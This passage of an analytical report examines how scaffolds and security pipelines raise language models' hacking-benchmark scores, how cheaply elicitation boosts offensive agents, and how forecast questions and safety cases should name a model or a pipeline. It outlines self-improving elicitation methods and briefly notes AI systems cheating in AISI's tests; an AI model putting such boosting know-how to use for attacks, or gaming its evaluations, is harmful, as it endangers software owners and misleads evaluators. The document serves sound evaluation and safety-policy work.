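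|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 | 6 months |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 | 22 months |

On Cybench, the low forecast rises from 55% to 90% in 17 months, or about 0.12 log-odds a month. This is close to the 0.1 assumed for Naptime. The two forecasts for January 2026 are 0.46 log-odds apart, so the lead then is about four months. The lead grows to six months at 90% because the high forecast rises faster.

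The lead on SWE-Bench Verified is nearly four times as long as the lead on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because far fewer people had tried to get good scores on Cybench. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their simple scaffold solved about 33% of the SWE-Bench tasks, while the best public scaffold solved 62.2%. A short lead on a hacking benchmark may therefore mean only that nobody has yet built a good pipeline for it.

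The uncertainty is also much larger than the lead. The 95% interval for the date of reaching 90% on Cybench with high elicitation runs from April 2026 to April 2029. In tests on older models and other benchmarks, the method's typical error was about 10 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap between 55% and 66%. Some of those tests covered only two months.

The researchers warned that their forecasts might be too slow because they did not account for reasoning models, which had just begun to appear. That warning seems justified. AISI's faster trend starts with the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, and Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that leading models could now solve some of its private challenges that had been out of reach. Irregular also lists Cybench scores among the public signs of a significant rise in ability. But these results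 come from different tasks and scaffolds, so they can't be used to measure the forecast's error. If minimal agents improved at 0.2 log-odds a month instead of 0.12, the four-month lead in January 2026 would shrink to just over two months.

### What $36 of computing adds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal more hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests had measured. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much an attacker could gain on a small budget, without expert advice or a stronger model.

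They used an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles for high-school students. They held back 36 puzzles for the final test. In a single attempt of up to 20 steps, the agent solved 58% of them on average. The researchers then tried five ways of improving it:

- More attempts at each puzzle.
- More steps in each attempt.
- Prompt refinement, in which the model reads its last failed attempt and rewrites its own instructions.
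- Self-training on 33 of the model's own successful attempts at other puzzles.
- Workflow refinement, in which the model redesigns the scaffold and keeps the versions that score well.

The best method raised the score by more than 40%, to at least 0.81, with less than $36 of computing time (eight GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips). This is a gain of about 1.1 log-odds, or 11 months of lead at the assumed trend of 0.1 log-odds per month.

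Prompt refinement helped most, and did better than the same number of independent attempts because the model could avoid repeating a mistake. More attempts and more steps also helped, but with diminishing returns, and agents with many steps often got stuck repeating one command. Self-training helped after five passes over the data, but after ten the model's answers were too similar for extra attempts to add much.

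Most of these gains depend on being able to retry after a failure. Someone who searches for flaws in a copy of a program can restore it after each failed attempt and use a validator to tell when one has worked. A live website may lock the account or block the attacker after a few tries. An attacker who gets only one chance has to improve the agent beforehand, through self-training or a better workflow, both of which take far more computing for the same benefit. The same scaffold can therefore give a much longer lead on source code than on live systems.

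A minimal agent can also make repeated attempts. Wei and colleagues compare an improved agent that can try many times with an original that tries once, so part of the 11 months comes from the extra attempts. They point out that developers' own tests already include some repetition, with 12 attempts per task for OpenAI's o3 and 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of the earlier tests they reviewed included prompt refinement, self-training or workflow refinement.

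### When a plain agent does as well

*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether InterCode-CTF needs an elaborate scaffold. EnIGMA, an agent with specially designed interactive tools, had the best earlier result, solving 72 of the 100 puzzles. The researchers, from Palisade Research, used a much simpler agent that wrote down a thought before each command, made one plan partway through, and could try each puzzle five times. It solved 81 of 85 puzzles, or 95%.

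The real gap is smaller than the difference between 95% and 72%. The researchers removed 15 puzzles they considered unsolvable, mostly because the puzzles relied on web pages no longer available. If EnIGMA's 72 successes were all among the remaining 85, it solved 85% of them. An early version of the plain agent, without the plan, scored 83%. The model may also have seen some answers in training, since it once submitted the solution to a different puzzle. The safest conclusion is that the plain agent did at least about as well as the elaborate one.

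By contrast, with a poor minimal agent, the benchmark's original scaffold, GPT-4o solved only 26 of the 85 puzzles in one attempt. Going from 26 to 81 is a gain of 3.8 log-odds, or more than three years at the assumed trend, without any security-specific coordination. When the researchers removed the improvements one at a time, the largest loss from a scaffold change was eight puzzles, from switching off a feature that made the model format its commands correctly. Removing the plan lost only three. A more complex method that explored several lines of attack in parallel did no better than the plain agent.

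Anyone who compares a pipeline with GPT-4o in the original scaffold would credit the pipeline with fixing badly formatted commands. g isolates what the pipeline adds only if the baseline is the best minimal agent available, given the same budget.

Palisade's study of crowdsourced elicitation, by Petrov and Volkov, shows how much g can also vary between tasks. In March 2025 they invited teams to enter AI agents in two hacking competitions. One entrant, CAI, used a custom scaffold that had taken about 500 hours to develop, while Palisade entered Claude Code with little more than a prompt. Both solved 19 of 20 challenges in the first competition, so the lead was zero. In the second, CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and Claude Code solved 5, a difference of 1.7 log-odds, or 17 months at the assumed trend.

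Both numbers are misleading. Four of the seven agents in the first competition solved 19 challenges, so the test was too easy to separate them. About two-thirds of the challenges in the second competition required the agent to connect to another computer, which Palisade's setup did not support. A basic network connection, which is not unique to security pipelines, might have closed much of the 17-month gap.

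### When the gain does not stay constant

The first formula assumes that g is constant. But g falls if newer models learn to do what the pipeline used to do for them, as general-purpose agents did in 2026 when they began to choose their own search methods.

Suppose again that the bare model's horizon starts at one hour and doubles every 6 months. The pipeline starts with g = 4, but g now halves every 12 months.

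| Months from start | Bare model's horizon | g | Pipeline's horizon | Pipeline's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 4 | 4 hours | 12 months |
| 12 | 4 hours | 2 | 8 hours | 6 months |
| 24 | 16 hours | 1 | 16 hours | 0 months |

The formula still works if g is the value when the pipeline reaches the milestone. The bare model is then log2(g) doublings behind, and each doubling takes d months. But the lead now depends on the milestone. The pipeline reaches four-hour tasks a year before the bare model, and both reach 16-hour tasks at the same time. A forecaster who used today's g for the 16-hour milestone would wrongly expect a one-year lead.

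The gain can also rise as models improve. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that small models struggled to learn to use tools. Naptime similarly did little for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A pipeline may therefore add almost nothing to a weak model, a lot to one that can only just use its tools, and less to one that can manage without them. If a pipeline hinders a model, as XBOW's did with early reasoning models, g is below 1 and the lead is negative.

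Combining techniques causes a similar difficulty. If two techniques each double a model's ability and their effects multiply, g is 4 and their leads add up to 12 months. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined gains are usually smaller. In one case they describe, the developers of AlphaCode, a programming system, added six techniques in turn, and its success rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. One technique accounted for 3.8 points of the rise, and three others slightly lowered the score.

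Some evidence suggests that g was still large for certain systems in 2026. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites AgentFlow, in which an automated search for better scaffolds greatly improved an open model's results. If software can design scaffolds, finding a good one for a new model may take only a short search. The paper also argues that scaffolds become commodities once they are published. Attackers can then download the pipeline, so its lead over bare models is not a lead over attackers.

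### Measuring the lead directly

A forecaster can avoid estimating g by finding the first bare model that matches an older pipeline's score on the same tasks. AISI measured the gap between open and closed models this way. On short hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older, but on simulated networks it matched only a model seven months older, so the lag depends on the task.

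XBOW's public tasks allow a rough estimate of this kind for a pipeline. PentestGPT V2 scored 85.0% with GPT-5.2, while Codex averaged 79.8% with the same model, a difference of 0.36 in log-odds. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Codex improved from 67.3% to 92.3%, or about 0.2 in log-odds a month. At that rate, the pipeline's lead was a little under two months. It may have been somewhat longer, because Codex had a larger budget with GPT-5.5, which makes the trend look steeper than it was.

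This method works only after a bare model has caught up with the pipeline. To measure Code-Augur's lead, someone would have to run Claude Code with each new model on the same versions of the same programs until it found as many new flaws as Code-Augur did. By then many of those flaws would be public, and the newer models' training data might include descriptions of them.

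## Which system a forecast should name

A pipeline may be two months or two years ahead of the model inside it, so a forecast of dangerous capability needs to specify whether it covers the pipeline or the model alone. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise people who design safety tests to start from the decision the test will inform. The same advice applies to forecasts, because a developer deciding whether to release a model needs a different date from a hospital deciding how quickly to install software updates.

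A forecast can be about one of four things: a model in a fixed standard scaffold, a model with the best elicitation a stated budget allows, any automated pipeline, or an observed result in the world.

### Four possible units

A fixed scaffold is best for following progress from one model to the next. Developers and government testers can run it before a model's release, and anyone can repeat the test once the model is on sale. AISI measures models' time horizons this way, but its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task hides much of what models can do. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the institute's shorter hacking tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increases the best models' time horizon (at an 80% success rate) from about 2 hours to 14.

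Even the comparison over time is less reliable than it looks, because a fixed token limit understates the ability of newer models more than that of older ones. Newer models make better use of a large budget, so the trend for models released over the previous year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

METR had already tested models in the scaffolds Claude Code and Codex when *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an essay on its time horizons, said that it used only its own scaffold. The essay argues that METR therefore misses much recent practical progress, which the essay attributes to those two scaffolds. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares them with METR's usual scaffolds on software tasks, resampling the results many times to see how much chance could matter. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code did better in 50.7%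 of the samples, or about half. With GPT-5, Codex did better in only 14.5%. A security pipeline might still add a lot on hacking tasks, but a simple scaffold is not always far behind a popular one. METR's preliminary results also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in one of METR's usual scaffolds and GPT-5 in the other, so a single fixed scaffold can favour one developer's model.

For deciding whether to release a model, the best elicitation under a stated budget is more useful, because attackers will not limit themselves to a standard scaffold. METR (2024) advised testers to use the highest-performing version of a scaffold and to sort the remaining failures by whether better elicitation could fix them. Developers are in the best position to do this, since they can train a model for the task and test a version that does not refuse. Scores obtained this way are harder to compare over time,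 because a rise may be due to the model or to the scaffold. As Pimpale and colleagues point out, the best public scores show the real frontier, but nearly every one comes from a different scaffold.

METR (2026) describes three ways to state the budget: comparing scores at the same spending, comparing the cost of reaching the same score, and spending until the score stops rising. For hacking, the most informative figure is often the expected cost of a success, which is the price of one attempt divided by its chance of success. For example, someone who wanted to find the OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found would have had to budget for all thousand runs, not just the cheap one that succeeded. This unit leaves out pipelines that combine several models, such as MDASH, and techniques that nobody has invented yet.

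If a forecast names any automated pipeline, one success by anyone settles the question. This gives the earliest warning to people who defend software, who need to know when an attack becomes possible by any means. Builders can demonstrate their own pipelines, and a contest such as DARPA's can measure several under the same rules. But nobody can establish that no pipeline has succeeded, because builders may keep their results private. These results over time are also a poor measure of progress in AI, since a better fuzzer or a larger budget can raise the score too.

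Measuring an observed result requires no access to a model, only evidence that maintainers confirmed a flaw, a public catalogue listed it, and someone credited AI with finding it. A question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative about cyber operations against critical infrastructure in G20 countries relies on similar evidence, such as reports from major news organisations, government agencies and security firms. Observed results help a government decide how much to spend on defence, and they show whether earlier warnings were right. They arrive late, though, and depend on what people publish. Criminals seldom announce the flaws they find, and companies that sell AI have a reason to credit it with discoveries.

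### One milestone, four dates

Suppose the milestone is finding an unknown, probably exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. The table shows the first well-documented result for each unit that could have met this milestone.

| Unit | Result | Date | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any automated pipeline | Big Sleep's flaw in SQLite | 1 November 2024 | People filtered the code changes it examined |
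| Observed result | The same flaw, which SQLite's developers had fixed | 1 November 2024 | The flaw had not reached an official release |
| Best elicitation under a stated budget | o3's flaw in the Linux kernel, from 100 runs of one prompt | 22 May 2025 | An expert chose the code and recognised the correct report |
| Fixed standard scaffold | Opus 4.6's flaws in open-source software | Early February 2026 | Anthropic did not use an established standard test, and other agents had found unknown flaws earlier |

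The dates for the same milestone are 15 months apart. The last one is late partly because OpenAI's standard tests in 2025 did not include a search for unknown flaws in large programs. An earlier model might have passed such a test.

Where the line falls between elicitation and a pipeline also affects when a question is settled. Big Sleep was Gemini 1.5 Pro with a debugger and a few other tools. If security tools count as elicitation, its discovery could have settled that version of the question in November 2024 as well, had Google published its budget.

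A strict judge might reject Big Sleep's flaw, whichever system the forecast names, because ordinary users never received the faulty version of SQLite. The next candidate would be the OpenSSL flaw that Google announced on 20 November 2024, which a fuzzer found using a harness written by a language model. The judge would have to decide whether AI deserves the credit and whether an attacker could have exploited the flaw.

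### How wording affected earlier questions

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025. One question asked for the best score by the end of the year on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* gives the rules. Any AI system with any scaffold could count, provided that its computing cost no more than a human's wages for the same task. The system was allowed up to ten attempts, because teams in hacking competitions can usually submit more than one answer. Respondents were therefore forecasting the best score by any pipeline within a budget.

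*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI, reports a median forecast of 62% and a result of 82%. Epoch AI suspects that some respondents did not extrapolate the existing trend and that others expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores. When a question depends on published scores, forecasters must predict what developers will disclose as well as what their models can do.

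The survey also gave respondents an outdated starting point. It listed the best score so far as 35%, although a US government institute had measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The forecast rise from 35% to 62% is 1.1 in log-odds. The same rise from 45% would give 71%, so the outdated figure could account for nearly half of the error. Pimpale and colleagues' high-elicitation forecast for January 2026, 66%, was also too low.

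Small differences in the rules changed which results counted. For SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the organisers rejected a score of 71.7% for o3 because it was the best of five attempts. They reasoned that a programmer fixing a real bug cannot check the answer against hidden tests. On Cybench, a trader on Manifold noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have solved 30 tasks, but technical problems had limited the test to 37 of the 40. Its score was therefore 81% of the tasks attempted or 75% of the full set.

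Another question, Metaculus' *OpenAI flags medium AI cybersecurity risk by 2025*, was whether OpenAI would report a system with at least Medium cybersecurity risk, before safeguards, by the end of 2025. It resolved as Yes because Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for finding information online, had reached Medium early that year. In April, OpenAI replaced its risk framework and stopped tracking persuasion, which left a similar question about persuasion without an answer. If Deep Research had appeared after the change, the cybersecurity question might have been hard to resolve too.

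In May, the organisers expected to resolve the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as ambiguous for the same reason, but they eventually resolved it as Yes. When a company redefines its scale, someone has to judge whether the new level matches the old one. Eli Lifland made that judgement for this survey and also took part in it, staying anonymous on the leaderboard because of his role as judge, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

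It can also be unclear whether OpenAI has reported that a system reached one of its higher risk levels. Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these cybersecurity risk levels* (2025) asks when OpenAI will first report that a system has achieved High and Critical. Its only forecaster chose 20 April 2026 for High and 23 April 2027 for Critical. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI decided to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, but it is unclear whether this counts as reporting that a system has achieved High. OpenAI's 2026 statement about preparing for Critical capabilities with its model Astra is similarly ambiguous, since a company can prepare for a level before any model reaches it.

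OpenAI has also described High in different ways. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience* counts models as High if they can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, whereas its system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max referred to automating attacks. A forecaster who relied on the first description might expect models to reach High sooner. Gekker and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds that experts can easily agree on and settling any disagreement while designing the test, before there are results.

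Benchmarks can also become too easy. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in Cybench, so it can no longer distinguish between the strongest systems. To handle this problem, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* will resolve on new tasks if METR releases a clear successor to its current ones with comparable difficulty.

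### A question for 2027

A forecast question could take as its milestone the kind of attack that Mythos Preview did not manage on the Linux kernel, one carried out over a network:

*Will an automated system find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel and use it to take full control of another machine over a network, in a test that starts in 2027 and costs no more than $20,000?*

| Condition | Rule |
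|---|---|
| System | Any combination of models and other programs. The builders hand it over before the test and cannot change it afterwards. |
| Judge | AISI, or another testing body with no financial interest in the system. |
| Target | The newest stable kernel on the starting day, in a standard server installation with its default protections and the kernel's file-sharing service switched on. The system has no account on the target machine. |
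| Tools | Anything the builders install beforehand, including fuzzers and debuggers. During the test, the system can reach its models but not the rest of the internet. |
| Budget | $20,000 for models and computing at public prices, including all failed attempts, and 30 days. The judge tells the system these limits. |
| Human help | None during the test. Nobody may narrow the search, give hints or choose among the results. |
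| Source code | The full kernel source and its public history up to the starting day, but no unpublished bug reports. |
| Validation | The judge runs the attack against ten new machines that the system could not access earlier. The attack must retrieve a secret from at least three, using a flaw that the kernel's developers confirm they did not know about. |
| Publication | The judge publishes the result and cost by 31 March 2028, but may withhold technical details until a fix is available. If no judge publishes a success by then, the answer is No. |

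Some of these rules make the test less realistic. Gekker and colleagues point out that a real attacker would normally have internet access, but that a system with access may look up a known flaw. Cutting the connection makes it easier to tell whether the system found the flaw itself. The new machines protect against the kind of cheating AISI found in its own tests.

The budget includes failed attempts because they are part of what a success costs. It excludes the engineers' work before the test, which could cost far more, so a Yes would not mean that an attacker starting from nothing could do the same for $20,000. A No could mean that every system failed, that nobody arranged a test, or that a successful attacker kept quiet. The question therefore resolves on a documented demonstration, which may come later than the ability.

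A companion question could keep the other rules but limit the system to one model in a simple loop with a shell, standard tools and a one-paragraph instruction. If forecasters repeated both questions each year, the time between the two successes would show how long pipelines led a model alone on the same task.

### The case for forecasting pipelines

The argument for pipelines starts from the premise that harm comes from the systems people use. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that unskilled attackers once needed a better programmer's code to exploit even known flaws, whereas Claude Code can now write and run such code on request. Testing the model with only a prompt would miss part of this danger, because the novice would still have to run the code and fix its errors. But Claude Code is a general-purpose agent, not a pipeline built to find vulnerabilities,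 so the premise supports testing whichever systems attackers will use, and those may be minimal agents.

The next premise is that pipelines can reach a milestone before language models alone do. Big Sleep's discovery came almost seven months before o3's, though people helped with both. On other tasks the lead has been close to zero. A forecaster can accept this premise without expecting a long lead every time.

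The argument also relies on the premise that tests of models alone set no upper bound on what those models can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue for this premise in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a different prompt, more training or better tools, and testers cannot reliably tell when they have found the best combination. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo's improvement with Naptime, which required no change to the model.

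If all three premises hold, someone who wants to know how early the danger could arrive should forecast what the strongest pipeline can do. A forecast of how models perform in a standard test could give a later date, and attackers might already have the ability by then.

However, the premise about upper bounds also limits what pipeline tests can show. Testing pipelines can raise the lower bound, but it can't establish an upper bound, because an eleventh pipeline might succeed where ten have failed.

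Evaluators may be able to set a practical limit instead. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers assessing misuse by people need to consider only what attackers could get out of a model. A developer that puts more skill, money and access into elicitation than any likely attacker, and still fails, has good evidence that those attackers would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current tests meet this standard, especially against governments. The developer also loses its advantage over attackers if it releases the model's weights or someone steals them, because attackers can then retrain the model as well.

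Testing with a larger token budget can provide further evidence. If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, AISI treats the score as a lower bound. If the score has levelled off, more tokens in the same scaffold will probably add little. AISI is trying to work out how large a budget testers need before they can draw this conclusion. The model might still score higher in a different scaffold, but a level score would make some explanations for a failure, such as too small a budget, less likely.

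### The case for forecasting models

The main argument for naming the model is that its developer controls it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to testing its most advanced models during development and before deployment, and to holding back any model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice also sets out how developers should test and secure their models, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI can delay a model but cannot withdraw every fuzzer and scaffold that someone might combine with it. A forecast about the model therefore gives the date when the company must act.

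*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a system is not capable enough to create unacceptable cyber risk. The developer describes an attacker, a method and a target, chooses test tasks that represent the attack, and measures whether AI lets the attacker perform like a more skilled one. Each step needs evidence, including evidence of good elicitation. The argument fails if a likely scaffold could make the system much more capable than the tests suggest, so a developer who tests only the model must still account for pipelines.

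A safety margin is one way to deal with this. Suppose that safeguards become necessary when a system can complete tasks that take an expert 16 hours, and that the best expected pipeline quadruples a model's time horizon. The developer should then act when the model reaches four hours in a minimal agent. But the margin fails if someone later builds a pipeline that multiplies the horizon by eight, because a model that scored just under four hours can then handle tasks of almost 32 hours without any change to the model itself.

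Barnett and Thiergart have a similar worry about the safety buffers in companies' frameworks. These buffers depend on warning signs appearing well before the dangerous ability, but a better elicitation method could produce both at once.

Regular retesting makes the margin safer. AISI lists new agent frameworks and new elicitation methods among the reasons to test a model again after its release. Goemans and colleagues also recommend that developers monitor new kinds of attack and revise the safety argument when necessary. Retesting helps only if the developer can still respond. A company can restrict access to a model on its own servers but cannot recall one that people have downloaded, so an open model needs a larger margin from the start.

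Another objection to forecasting what pipelines can do is that nobody can test every combination of models and tools, and the date of the first success depends on how many people try. Setting a budget and a fixed list of tasks makes the problem more manageable. Testers can also run each new model both in a few published pipelines and in a minimal agent. This would miss private systems, but it would show whether the gap between the pipelines and the minimal agent was growing.

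Pipelines also make it easy to credit AI with a fuzzer's success. Fuzzing alone could trigger more than half of the planted flaws in DARPA's final, so a pipeline could find many of them even if its model contributed nothing. The owner of an attacked computer has no reason to care which component found the flaw, but a forecaster who wants to know whether AI has created a new danger does, because attackers have had fuzzers for years. A test can isolate the models' contribution by also running the same pipeline with its models switched off, at the same cost, and counting only what the models add.

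### Whether a scaffold reveals an ability or adds one

Whether a forecast should name a model or a pipeline depends partly on whether the pipeline's scaffold reveals an ability the model already had or adds a new one. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers both possibilities when it describes elicitation as a way to "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities. If the scaffold only revealed the ability, the model was already dangerous before anyone built the scaffold, but if the scaffold added it, the model is only one part of the system that has the ability.

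Some cases are fairly clear. The sentence that Glazunov and Brand added to Naptime's prompt contained no hacking knowledge, so the higher score that followed came from an ability Gemini 1.5 Flash already had. By contrast, the log-file add-on that Microsoft's engineers wrote for MDASH supplied knowledge from outside the models.

Two experiments can help with the cases in between. Testers can remove the model and keep the tools. If they still find the flaws, the ability comes from the tools. They can also keep the scaffold and use a weaker model. Naptime's tools did little for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while GPT-4 Turbo did badly without them. When both parts are necessary, as they were there, the ability belongs to the combination, and no experiment can divide it neatly between the model and the tools.

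For a decision about releasing a model, it is more practical to ask what an attacker would still have to supply. If that is only a short prompt or a free debugger, the developer should treat the ability as the model's own, because release gives attackers nearly everything they need. If it is a large private database or months of expert engineering, fewer people can use the ability, and the developer may have more time.

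The system a forecast should name also depends on the attacker. AISI matches elicitation to different kinds of attacker, who vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing they can afford. A scaffold that a government could build in a week might be out of reach for a novice until someone publishes it.

More capable models reduce what the attacker has to supply. In Palisade's first competition, Claude Code matched CAI's custom scaffold. A forecaster who had credited CAI's result to that scaffold would have wrongly expected attackers to need 500 hours of engineering.
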